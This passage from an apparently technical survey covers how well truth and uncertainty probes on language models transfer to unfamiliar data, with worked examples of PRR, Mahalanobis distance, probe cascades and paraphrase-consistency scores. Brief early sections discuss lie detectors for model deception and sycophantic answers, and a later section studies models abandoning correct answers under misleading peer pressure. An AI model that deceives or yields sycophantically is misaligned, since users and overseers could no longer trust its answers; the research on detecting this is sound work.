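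Liu and colleagues had run such a test on more ordinary material, training probes on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and testing them on three other tasks (answering short questions, completing sentences and summarising). Accuracy in Llama 2 7B was about 70%, compared with 54% for the probe trained only on TruthfulQA and 65% for asking the model directly. A logistic probe reached 79% when the training data included the test datasets, so roughly two-thirds of its advantage over guessing remained on unfamiliar tasks. The variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples from each, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

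This is good evidence of a shared component, but GPT models wrote many of the wrong answers, so a probe could gain some accuracy by detecting the models' writing style. None of the three test tasks involved pressure to agree with a user.

### Harder statements and added context

Even a probe trained on many kinds of truth may work only for statements that a model can check quickly. Poulis and colleagues kept the subject the same and increased the number of steps needed to judge a statement. Probes trained on single facts about cities handled negations and pairs of facts well, but not statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on lists of two cities, which need no real counting, scored 0.57 on the five-city lists. A probe trained on the five-city lists scored 0.82, so the first probe had missed usable information, as the shop's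 refund probe did. Some of the gap could be due to length, since the harder statements were also longer.

Training probes on more kinds of statement can't fix some of their failures on arithmetic. A probe trained on single operations such as "37 + 15 = 52" scored 0.96 on simple facts about cities, which is strong evidence for a general truth direction. But when the prompt asked whether a three-operation sum was correct, a probe trained on such sums scored only 0.59. The 8-billion-parameter model had probably not computed the answer by the end of the prompt, which would leave little for any probe to detect.

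Asking a model to judge statements can make its truth directions for different kinds of statement more alike. Probes trained on two-operation sums transferred weakly to facts when the model only read the statements, but scored 0.96 on facts when the prompt asked whether each statement was correct and ended in "Answer:". Probes trained without the question sometimes failed sharply when the researchers added it, so a detector has to be trained on prompts like those it will be used on.

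*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) studied the effect of placing background text, such as a fact-check, before a claim. In four models, the researchers measured the angle between the truth vector with this context and the one without it. The angle was close to 90 degrees in the early layers, fell sharply towards the middle layers and never reached zero. Context that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector more than context that agreed with it.

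These angles are weaker evidence about truth than they seem. For each claim, the team told the model once to support it and once to refute it, and took the difference between the two hidden states as the truth vector. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" would reverse the vectors both with and without context, so the angle between them would stay the same. The experiment therefore measures how context changes the model's representation of supporting or refuting a claim, whether or not the claim is true. It also doesn't show whether a probe trained without context would start making mistakes when context is added.

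Training on many kinds of statement is still the best available remedy for someone building a lie detector. Ying and colleagues recommend it but warn that even a broadly trained probe may miss new kinds of deception. Who wrote the lies may matter as much as how varied they are. One hypothesis Anthropic describes for earlier failures is that detectors learn the wrong features when they are trained on lies someone else wrote for the model. The five kinds of truth consist of statements someone else wrote, while the sycophantic set contains answers the model chose itself, and this difference may partly explain the poor transfer between them.

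## Uncertainty probes away from their training data

Truth probes often fail on kinds of statement missing from their training data, and probes that estimate whether a model's own answer is right have the same weakness. A developer usually trains such a probe on questions with known answers, then uses it on whatever people ask. Stacey and colleagues tested the effect of this mismatch with an evaluation framework called ProbeDrift. They trained over 2,000 probes on data that differed more and more from the test questions. On short answers, the probes lost much of their accuracy and nearly always did worse than the probability the model assigned to its answer, a score that needs no training.

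### Four kinds of uncertainty score

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its uncertainty is 1 minus that product. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, its probability is 0.72 and its uncertainty is 0.28. Stacey and colleagues tried eight other methods that need no training, most of which compare several answers to the same question. None did better than this one on short answers when averaged over two models.

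Hidden-state probes average the hidden states of the answer's tokens at one layer and feed the result to a small neural network.

Attention-based probes use attention weights, which record how much each token draws on earlier ones. The probe Uhead combines these weights with token probabilities, while Lookback Lens uses only the share of attention that goes to the prompt rather than to the answer written so far.

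Density-based methods measure how unusual a hidden state is compared with the training data, using the Mahalanobis distance:

D(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here μ is the average training vector and Σ is the covariance matrix of the training vectors. If the entries vary independently, D is the sum of each entry's squared difference from its average, divided by that entry's variance. In the shop's training data, the first entry has an average of 0 and a variance of 4. If the second entry also averages 0 but has a variance of only 0.25, "I want my money back", at (2, 0), has a distance of 4/4, or 1, and "Kindly reverse the charge", at (−1, 3), has a distance of 1/4 + 9/0.25, or 36.25.

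The distance correctly marks the formal message as unfamiliar, but the formal parcel enquiry at (−1, −3) has the same distance, and the shop's old probe classified it correctly. Models don't always get unfamiliar inputs wrong. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a training step. The method measures how far each answer token lies from the tokens of correct training answers at every layer, and averages these distances over the answer. It then fits a linear regression to relate the averages to answer quality. A variant subtracts each token's distance to a background collection of text, so that general oddness counts for less.

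### Scoring five answers

Stacey and colleagues compare methods by their prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). The evaluator throws out answers one at a time, the most uncertain first, and records the average correctness of those that remain. A good score removes wrong answers early, so the average rises quickly. The ratio compares the area under this curve with the areas for random and perfect rejection:

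PRR = (area for the score − area for random) / (area for perfect − area for random)

Suppose five answers, A to E, have uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and that C and E are wrong.

| Answers kept | Share right | Share right with perfect rejection | Share right with random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| A, B, C | 0.67 | 1 | 0.60 |
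| A, B | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.803 | 0.870 | 0.60 |

If we take the averages as the areas, the PRR is (0.803 − 0.60) / (0.870 − 0.60), or 0.75. It is below 1 only because the score rejects D, which is right, before C. Random rejection gets a PRR of 0, and a negative PRR means the score tends to reject good answers first. Unlike AUROC, PRR also works when answers are partly right.

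### The results on short answers

The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Three datasets had answers of about two words: SciQ (science questions), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and CoQA (conversations about a passage). The team graded the answers with AlignScore, a program that rates how well an answer agrees with the reference. Every probe had 1,800 training examples, from one of five sources:

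- the same dataset as the test
- nine other datasets, with 200 examples from each
- MedQUAD, a single set of medical questions
- three summarisation datasets
- one summarisation dataset

The table shows the average PRR on short answers for Llama.

| Method | Same dataset | Nine others | MedQUAD | Three summarisation sets | One summarisation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
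| Hidden states, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Uhead (one layer) | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.13 | 0.19 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Answer probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe scored only 0.06 higher than the answer's probability on familiar data, and 0.11 to 0.31 lower on unfamiliar data. With Gemma, the probe scored lower even on familiar data, at 0.58 against 0.64. A developer whose users ask short factual questions would therefore gain little from a trained probe and risk losing much more on unfamiliar data.

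Answer probability has no training set, so its 0.57 in all five columns comes from the same calculation on the same questions. The constant result therefore doesn't show that answer probability copes well with new data. The result does vary with the type of question, from 0.45 on CoQA to 0.69 on TriviaQA.

MedQUAD reduced performance more than the summaries did on average, even though it involves the same task as the tests. Its long, free-form answers are a likely reason, since the test answers average about two words. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their five settings mix changes of task, subject, answer length and difficulty, so the settings can't be cleanly ordered by how far they are from the training data.

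Linear probes trained and tested on each dataset separately could do well, so the hidden states still contained information about correctness in the new settings. As with the shop's refund probe, the main fault was in how the original probe read the hidden states.

### Long answers and unreliable labels

Answers in the other three datasets were longer, averaging 37 words. One, PubmedQA, contains questions about biomedical research, and the other two involve summarizing news. On all three, the middle-layer probe's PRR with Llama was 0.32 after training on the same dataset and between 0.03 and 0.12 otherwise. Answer probability was no better than chance, with a PRR of −0.01.

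Answer probability fails here partly because it falls as answers get longer. An answer of fifty tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a probability of only 8%, whether or not it is correct. Length can't be the whole reason, though, because perplexity corrects for length and still scored only 0.03.

Wrong labels may also be part of the problem. One author compared pairs of answers without seeing their scores, and the team measured how closely each automatic grader agreed with that author, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). AlignScore's agreement was 0.84 on SciQ but only 0.32 on news summaries. GPT-5, used as a judge, reached 0.80 on SciQ and 0.52 on the summaries. These figures are rough, with only 50 pairs per dataset, but they suggest that many of the long-answer labels were wrong.

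The team retrained the middle-layer probe with labels from GPT-5. The table shows its PRR on PubmedQA, with Llama.

| Labels used in training | Grader in the test | Same dataset | Nine others | Three summarisation sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |

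When GPT-5 graded the test, the new training labels raised the PRR from 0.06 to 0.46 for probes trained on summaries. Probes trained on the nine other datasets reached 0.32 with the old labels, and the new labels made no difference. So part of the apparent failure came from how the test was graded and part from the training labels.

The bottom row shows that the two graders apply different criteria. Llama answered some PubmedQA questions with only "yes" or "no", and these answers got low AlignScores. A probe trained on AlignScore could therefore gain accuracy by detecting one-word answers, which would help little on summaries. The good results with GPT-5 also call for caution, because GPT-5 supplied both the training labels and the test grades, and the probe could have learned its grading habits as well as which answers are correct.

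### Choices that look harmless on familiar data

Several design choices barely affected the probes until the data changed. The table gives averages over six models, tested on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubmedQA.

| Hidden states used | Same dataset | Nine others | Three summarisation sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over the answer | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Last layer, average over the answer | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
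| Middle layer, last answer token only | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

A developer who tested only on familiar data would see differences of 0.02 to 0.04 and might reasonably choose the most convenient option. On summaries, the same choices removed more than half of the remaining PRR. One of the six models, Qwen2.5 3B, did better with layers after the middle, so the best layer varies by model.

Adding or removing layers in the probe's network made little difference, and doubling or quadrupling the training data had no consistent effect. Linear probes transferred as well as the neural network when the team trained them by gradient descent. When the team solved for the weights directly, the linear probes transferred much worse, but they also scored lower on familiar data, so an ordinary test would have revealed the problem.

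In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) independently reached a similar conclusion. They compared 19 kinds of probe input across five models and seven question-answering datasets. Few inputs did better than raw hidden states and attention when the training and test data matched, but much of that advantage disappeared on new datasets. Probes given more compact inputs, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, kept more of their accuracy.

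Stacey and colleagues, by contrast, found token probabilities to be a poor input on their own. The studies may disagree because they tested different kinds of shift. Srey and colleagues moved probes between short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which all have brief answers, while ProbeDrift also moved them from summaries to questions.

### A hundred classifiers with the same test score

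In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues described training as underspecified when choices that leave test scores alone change behaviour on new data. Their language experiment used BERT, an early language model from Google. They trained five copies from scratch, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The accuracy of the 100 classifiers on the standard test ranged only from 83.4% to 84.4%.

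The team then ran the classifiers on stress tests. Some added spelling mistakes or empty phrases such as "and true is true". Another, HANS, used pairs of sentences that share most of their words although one doesn't follow from the other. On most of these tests, accuracy varied between classifiers by far more than one point. The rank correlation between standard accuracy and accuracy on HANS was 0.07, so choosing the classifier with the best standard accuracy would barely have helped to find one that did well on HANS. Results on different stress tests were also mostly weakly correlated, so a classifier that handles one kind of change may fail on another.

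In a related experiment on stereotypes, one hundred BERT classifiers rated how similar sentences were, and their ratings agreed with people's about equally well (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). The team then measured how much more similar each classifier rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between this gap and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the classifiers. A classifier could learn the task without learning the stereotype, but nothing in the training discouraged it from learning both.

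The uncertainty probes show the same pattern. Stacey and colleagues trained last-layer probes with five random seeds and tested them on SciQ. The standard deviation of the PRR was 0.03 after training on SciQ and 0.18 after training on summaries. The probes trained on summaries had an average PRR of −0.02, but one scored −0.33. The main ProbeDrift results come from single runs, so small differences between scores on data unlike the training data are unreliable, although averaging over several datasets makes the scores more stable.

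Underspecification explains only part of the decline. On SciQ, the middle-layer probes' average score fell from 0.62 to 0.29 when they were trained on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Most of that fall was common to the runs, so choosing a different seed couldn't have prevented it. The probes had learned how correctness shows up in summaries, which differs from how it shows up in short answers.

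### Studies that found better transfer

Some studies found smaller losses. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's reasoning would end in a correct answer. The probe worked almost as well when it was trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and tested on the harder OlympiadBench, and only slightly worse in the other direction. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) reports that probes trained on TriviaQA beat probability-based scores by 20 to 30 points on two other question-answering datasets.

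These shifts are modest by ProbeDrift's standards because the task stayed the same. Whether a probe beats a baseline also depends heavily on which baseline is used. In ProbeDrift's tests of Llama on SciQ, the probability of the whole answer had a PRR of 0.58, while perplexity, which uses the same token probabilities, had only 0.20. A probe could therefore easily beat perplexity and still do worse than the whole-answer probability.

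Other results are closer to ProbeDrift's. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested detectors that read individual neurons, and the detectors' AUROC fell from 0.783 within a subject area to 0.563 across areas. How well a probe transfers can depend as much on the model as on the method. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a correctness probe for a Llama model kept 81% of its advantage over a baseline that always guesses the more common label when it was moved to a new dataset. With Gemma and Qwen models, the moved probes did worse than this baseline on average.

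Stacey and colleagues also surveyed earlier papers and found that no two tested shift on the same combination of datasets. Over half tested only one kind of shift, and nearly half left out a strong untrained baseline. Vazhentsev and colleagues, for instance, reported that their density-based scores generalised strongly, using the setup that ProbeDrift's "nine others" setting copies. In that setting the plain distance score did generalise, rising from 0.30 to 0.35. Its PRR of −0.15 appeared only when it was trained on MedQUAD alone.

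### Predicting whether a program works

Code allows a cleaner test because running a program shows whether it is correct and the same problem can be solved in several programming languages. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two models write programs in Python, C++ and Java, then answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each program was correct. They compared the probability of "Yes" with a probe on the hidden state just before the answer. The table shows the AUROC for predicting whether the program passed its tests.

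| Model | Score | Trained on the same language | Trained on another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probability of "Yes" | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probe | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probability of "Yes" | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probe | 0.859 | 0.693 |

The probes had a large lead on the language they were trained on. On a new language, the lead shrank to 0.035 for Qwen, which was no longer statistically significant, and to almost nothing for gpt-oss. As in ProbeDrift, the untrained score was almost bound to stay stable, because each language serves as the test language equally often in both columns and the score's only adjustable setting is a temperature.

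Much of what the probes detected was the difficulty of the problem. Campos and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen's hidden state at the end of the problem description, before the model had written any code. On the training language, it predicted success as well as a probe that had seen the program (0.891 against 0.886). On a new language, every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64 when the team compared only programs written for the same problem. These methods can help decide which problems need testing, but they're poor at picking the best of several solutions.

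In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether long solutions to maths problems ended correctly. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier using only simple text features, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked. A high score on familiar data is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found a signal of correctness that will hold on unfamiliar data.

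Campos and colleagues also tried to make probes more robust by restricting their input. They looked for a six-dimensional part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. Copying this part from one program's hidden state to another's changes the model's answer accordingly. When a probe on this part predicted whether Qwen's verdict was right, its score fell only from 0.758 to 0.728 on a new language, while an ordinary probe's fell from 0.761 to 0.668. Probes on random six-dimensional parts did no better than the ordinary one, so the benefit didn't come from using fewer dimensions. But the method gave no significant advantage with gpt-oss, and no predictor of verdicts transferred reliably between two sets of Python problems.

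### Backing off to answer probability

If a probe is best on familiar data and answer probability is safer elsewhere, a system could switch between them. Stacey and colleagues propose a rule that does this gradually. It ranks a new example's Mahalanobis distance among those of the training examples and scales the rank to a number R, from near 0 for the most typical to near 1 for the most unusual. The two uncertainty scores, also converted to ranks, then get these weights:

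weight of answer probability = R + 0.5 if R ≤ 0.5, and 1 otherwise

weight of probe = 1 − weight of answer probability

An example with an R of 0.1 gets 60% of its score from answer probability and 40% from the probe. Once R passes 0.5, the probe has no influence.

On short answers with Llama, the combination had a PRR of 0.66 on familiar data, better than either score alone, and 0.61 after training on the nine other datasets. In the three harder settings it scored 0.57, the same as answer probability, because it effectively no longer used the probe. The rule therefore keeps the probe from lowering the combined score in those settings, but it doesn't make the probe more robust.

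The combination also gives the probe very little weight. Even if new examples were exactly like the training data, half of them would have an R above 0.5, and the probe's average weight would be only one-eighth. This hurts performance on long answers, where answer probability is uninformative. On familiar data, the combination scored 0.20 for these answers, compared with 0.32 for the probe alone. With Gemma, it also scored slightly lower than answer probability on short answers after training on the nine other datasets (0.61 against 0.64).

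One hybrid that Vazhentsev and colleagues tested does the reverse, using answer probability alone for familiar examples and adding the trained density score for unfamiliar ones. It did well after training on the nine other datasets, with a PRR of 0.59, but scored −0.14 after training on MedQUAD, presumably because it relied on the trained score where that score was weakest.

Collecting a few hundred labelled examples from the new setting may be a better use of effort. Srey and colleagues found that probes on strong features needed only about 128 to 256 examples to work well on data like their training set, and gained little from more. New examples address the fault directly, because the hidden states usually still contain the information and only the readout needs updating.

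### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

A system can also pass on cases where its probe's score is inconclusive. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a cascade to detect cyberattack requests, which passes on any request whose probe score falls between two thresholds. The team chose the thresholds on separate validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

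A cascade that passed about 8% of cases from the probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone. One version beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Passing on more cases eventually made the results worse, which suggests that the probe was more reliable than Flash when the probe's scores were extreme.

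Probes trained on short inputs generally performed worse on longer ones, and a cascade can correct the resulting mistakes only if their scores fall between the thresholds. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, the shop's old probe would send "Kindly reverse the charge", which it scored at 0.27, to the larger model, which could identify the refund request. If the same message had a hidden state of (−3, 3), the probe would score it at 0.05 and dismiss it without sending it to the larger model. The back-off rule would flag this vector as unusual because it measures distance from the training data, not from the probe's boundary.

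A shift can also change how many cases fall between the thresholds. If more scores land in the middle, more cases go to the larger model and the cost rises. If more scores move to the extremes, the probe decides more cases alone when it is least dependable. An operator doesn't need labels to measure the share of cases passed on, and a sudden change in that share is a warning that the inputs no longer resemble the training data.

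## Measuring confidence by asking in several wordings

One way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question in several wordings and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign that it may be wrong. Unlike an uncertainty probe, this method doesn't require labelled examples or access to the model's hidden states, and companies rarely provide that access for commercial models.

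### Grouping answers by meaning

To look for disagreement, a program must first recognise that "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are the same answer. The usual method comes from semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty that Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* and that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed further in the journal *Nature* in 2024. The method samples several answers to a question and, as *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains, groups two answers together if each entails the other. "Canberra" entails "a city in Australia" but not the other way round, so those two go into separate groups. A second language model usually judges entailment. The uncertainty is the entropy of the groups:

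H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

In the version given in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), each p is the share of answers in one group. H is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more groups.

Farquhar and colleagues repeat a single prompt, but the formula also works for answers to different wordings. Repeating a prompt measures how much the random choice of tokens changes the answer. *Compared to What?* (2026) notes that the result depends on the temperature, a setting that controls this randomness. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs agree even if another answer was almost as probable. Rewording the prompt changes the hidden state, so it can change the answer even at temperature zero.

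Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, explain why rewording might reveal a model's own confidence. They treat rewording as adding random noise, ε, to an average final hidden state, h. If w is the direction that separates answers A and B, the model picks A when w · (h + ε) is above 0. If w · ε follows the standard logistic distribution, the share of wordings that produce A is σ(w · h), the probability that softmax would give A at h. Rewordings that move the hidden state further would make the split more even, so the model would look less confident than it is.

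### A split of three to two

Suppose a model answers five wordings of one question as follows:

| Wording | Answer | Group |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of Australia?" | "Canberra" | 1 |
| "Which city is Australia's capital?" | "The capital is Canberra." | 1 |
| "Name the Australian capital." | "Sydney" | 2 |
| "Australia has which city as its capital?" | "Canberra, Australia" | 1 |
| "Which city serves as the capital of Australia?" | "That would be Sydney." | 2 |

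The groups hold 60% and 40% of the answers, so with natural logarithms the entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4), or 0.67. A system that answers only when the entropy is below 0.6 would decline here, even though the majority answer, Canberra, is right. It would answer after a four-to-one split, which has an entropy of 0.50. With five wordings and two answers, the entropy can only be 0, 0.50 or 0.67, so every threshold between 0.50 and 0.67 leads to the same decisions.

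The same five answers can also measure accuracy. The question scores 1 if only one wording has to get a right answer, and 0 if all of them have to. A benchmark score is the average over many questions. In the invented four-question table used earlier to explain variance, the two scores are 75% and 25%, although accuracy is 50% in each wording.

### Right once and right every time

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, calculated both measures for 13 models. Four were OpenAI models, and nine were open Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The questions came from TruthfulQA, GSM8K, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and MATH-500 (harder maths problems).

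GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. The team kept those that shared less than 80% of their words with the original and passed two automatic checks for equivalent meaning, which left about eight per question on GSM8K. The models answered without random sampling, so differences between answers came from the wording. The table shows results on TruthfulQA.

| Model | Right in the original wording | Right in at least one wording | Right in every wording |
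|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 72.2% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.2% | 75.5% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 35.7% | 63.0% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.8% | 51.0% | 13.1% |

Average accuracy over the wordings was still within four points of the original figure for all five models. Letting Qwen3 32B reason before answering raised the share of questions it got right in every wording to 69.8%, though on a smaller set of questions. The paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for this measure on the maths benchmarks, so the TruthfulQA results are safer to use.

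The gap between how often a model is right on every wording and how often it is right on at least one depends on the number of wordings. If a model had an independent 80% chance of answering each wording correctly, it would get all five wordings right on 33% of questions, but all ten right on 11%. With either five or ten wordings, it would almost always be right at least once.

Faghih and colleagues treat a single correct answer as evidence that the model has the knowledge, because it is unlikely to guess a free-form answer correctly by chance. This reasoning is convincing for names and numbers but weaker for TruthfulQA, where the main alternatives may be a popular myth and its denial.

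They tried to recover this knowledge by having models paraphrase each question before answering it. On SimpleQA, the share of right answers rose for six of seven models, but the share of wrong answers often rose much more. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and its wrong answers from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined to answer far less often. GPT-4.1's right answers rose by 2.4 points with almost no increase in wrong answers.

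### Faulty paraphrases

If a paraphrase changes the question, a model can answer every version correctly and still appear inconsistent. *Just rephrase it!* gives the example of a question about which part of the digestive system first changes food chemically. The correct option is saliva in the mouth. One expanded version adds that the organ works "through enzyme secretion", which makes the option "Enzymes in the stomach" seem more plausible.

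Even when few paraphrases are faulty, a question with several paraphrases can easily include a faulty one. Human annotators agreed with Faghih and colleagues' automatic checks on 98% of TruthfulQA pairs but only 92.4% of GSM8K pairs. If the other 7.6% of GSM8K pairs all had faulty paraphrases, and the faults were independent, about 47% of questions with eight paraphrases would have at least one faulty paraphrase.

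When GPT-5 also had to approve each paraphrase, the agreement on GSM8K rose to about 98%. With this extra check, the majority verdict differed from the original one on 2.0% of questions for GPT-4.1, down from 3.1%. That share halved for GPT-4.1-mini and barely changed for GPT-3.5, at about 13%. Faulty paraphrases may therefore explain a third to a half of this instability in the strongest models, but little of it in weaker ones.

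Paraphrasing can also hide uncertainty. When a language model rewrites an ambiguous question, it may keep only one reading, so all the answers agree. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) compared free paraphrasing with a method that alters the text without interpreting it. Paraphrasing lowered the AUROC for detecting ambiguous questions from 0.708 to 0.637.

### Answers that are wrong in every wording

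Disagreement across wordings is a useful warning of error only if it is more common when the model is wrong. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1's answers received mixed verdicts across wordings for 54% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 23% of those it had got right. Treating mixed verdicts as a yes-or-no warning gives an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.54 − 0.23) / 2, or about 0.66. For Llama 3.1 8B, mixed verdicts were slightly more common when the original answer was right (50% against 43%), so the warning would do worse than guessing. That model answered only 31% of the original questions correctly, and many of its right answers evidently depended on the wording.

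The warning also misses the 46% of GPT-4.1's errors where the verdict never changed. In some of these cases the model may have given different wrong answers, and grouping the answers by meaning could detect that. But a model that has learned a misconception will probably repeat it however the question is phrased.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 random samples. Semantic entropy separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors. On the science questions in SciQ, larger models made far fewer of the other errors but about as many of the repeated ones. They used one wording per question, so rewording might have exposed some of the repeated errors.

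Asking another model may be a better check than rewording the question. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. *SAC3* (2023) compares answers across both wordings and models.

### Related questions and social pressure

A model that answers a question correctly every time can still get it wrong when given misleading context. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%.

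They propose to identify fragile answers by asking about related facts. Their neighbour-consistency score is

score = p × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is the share of samples that answer the main question correctly, and each q is the same share for one of m related questions. Suppose a model always names Canberra as Australia's capital, but its shares on four related questions, such as where the country's parliament sits, are 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.2. The score is the fourth root of 0.16, or 0.63. If the model never answered one of the related questions correctly, the score would be 0. The formula requires the correct answers, so it can test a model's knowledge but can't provide a confidence score for a new question.

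The main experiment used 2,000 facts from science, the arts, social science and sport, with about eight related questions each. Xu and colleagues tested four models, each on the facts it had answered correctly every time, and compared the 35% of facts with the highest neighbour consistency to the 35% with the lowest. In one stress test, simulated peers either gave a wrong answer or discussed true facts about the wrong person or thing. Accuracy fell by 11% to 19% in the high-scoring groups and by 23% to 29% in the low-scoring ones. Asking models to reconsider usually reduced the losses, but step-by-step reasoning sometimes increased them.

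These losses are much smaller than the fall to 33.8%, probably because the main comparison used only one piece of misleading context. Pressure also differs from rewording because it adds false or distracting evidence. A model that gives some weight to what others say isn't necessarily making the same mistake as one that changes its answer after a paraphrase.

To make newly learned facts less fragile, the team developed structure-aware training. They first trained Qwen2.5-32B on many paraphrased questions and answers about 100 facts it had got wrong, then made two copies of the result. One copy, the teacher, stayed fixed and saw only the question. The other, the student, saw the question after a passage of related or irrelevant text, and learned to give each possible answer the same probability as the teacher did. The training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far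 the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

D = Σ p_teacher × log(p_teacher / p_student)

| Training | Accuracy without pressure | Average accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased questions and answers | 92.4% | 30.9% |
| Questions based on supporting evidence | 85.4% | 33.4% |
| Structure-aware training | 93.0% | 60.6% |

Training on paraphrases alone taught the model the facts but left them very fragile. The new method raised accuracy under pressure by 27 points over the better alternative, which the paper describes as reducing brittleness by about 30%. Xu and colleagues tested only one model on 100 facts. They acknowledge that teaching a model to ignore context could also make it resist genuine corrections.

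### Five wordings or one prompt

The neighbour-consistency test needs over 100 answers per fact. Rewording the question needs fewer, but five wordings still require five answers, plus the work of writing and checking the paraphrases and comparing the results. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) compares similarities among the wordings with similarities among the answers, and its original experiments used ten versions of each question.

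Wang and Zhang tested whether this extra computation is worthwhile. They compared 24 methods, including SPUQ, which measures how closely the answers to reworded questions resemble the original answer. The table shows the average AUROC for four models on three sets of open-ended questions.

| Method | Answers compared | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Model states its confidence in one answer | 1 | 0.722 |
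| Model states probabilities for several possible answers | 1 | 0.771 |
| Semantic entropy, one wording | 5 | 0.761 |
| SPUQ, five wordings | 5 | 0.776 |
| Inv-Entropy, five wordings | 5 | 0.756 |
| Stated probabilities, pooled over samples of one wording | 5 | 0.825 |

Asking once for the probabilities of several possible answers worked about as well as asking in five wordings. With GPT-5-mini it worked better, averaging an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.77 for SPUQ and 0.72 for semantic entropy. If a system can generate five answers, pooling stated probabilities seems a better use of them.

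The comparison doesn't rule out a better rewording method. SPUQ and Inv-Entropy compare answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which can miss a changed name or number. Wang and Zhang found that entailment-based methods generally did better than embedding-based ones, but they did not test semantic entropy on answers to several wordings.

*Just rephrase it!* compares rewording with the probability a model gives its answer to a single prompt, as measures of confidence. On ARC-Challenge, using ten expanded versions of each question raised Mistral 7B's AUROC from 0.741 to 0.847. But the majority answer was right 60.2% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the answer to the original prompt. The Brier score, which penalises both wrong answers and misplaced confidence, was almost the same with rewording (0.509) as without (0.503).

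Rewording worked much better than repeating the original prompt for Mistral, but for Llama 2 13B, repetition had a higher AUROC than three of the four rewording styles on every benchmark. A system that uses rewording could avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping the answer to the original question and using the other wordings only to decide how far to trust that answer.

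## Declining to answer when information is missing

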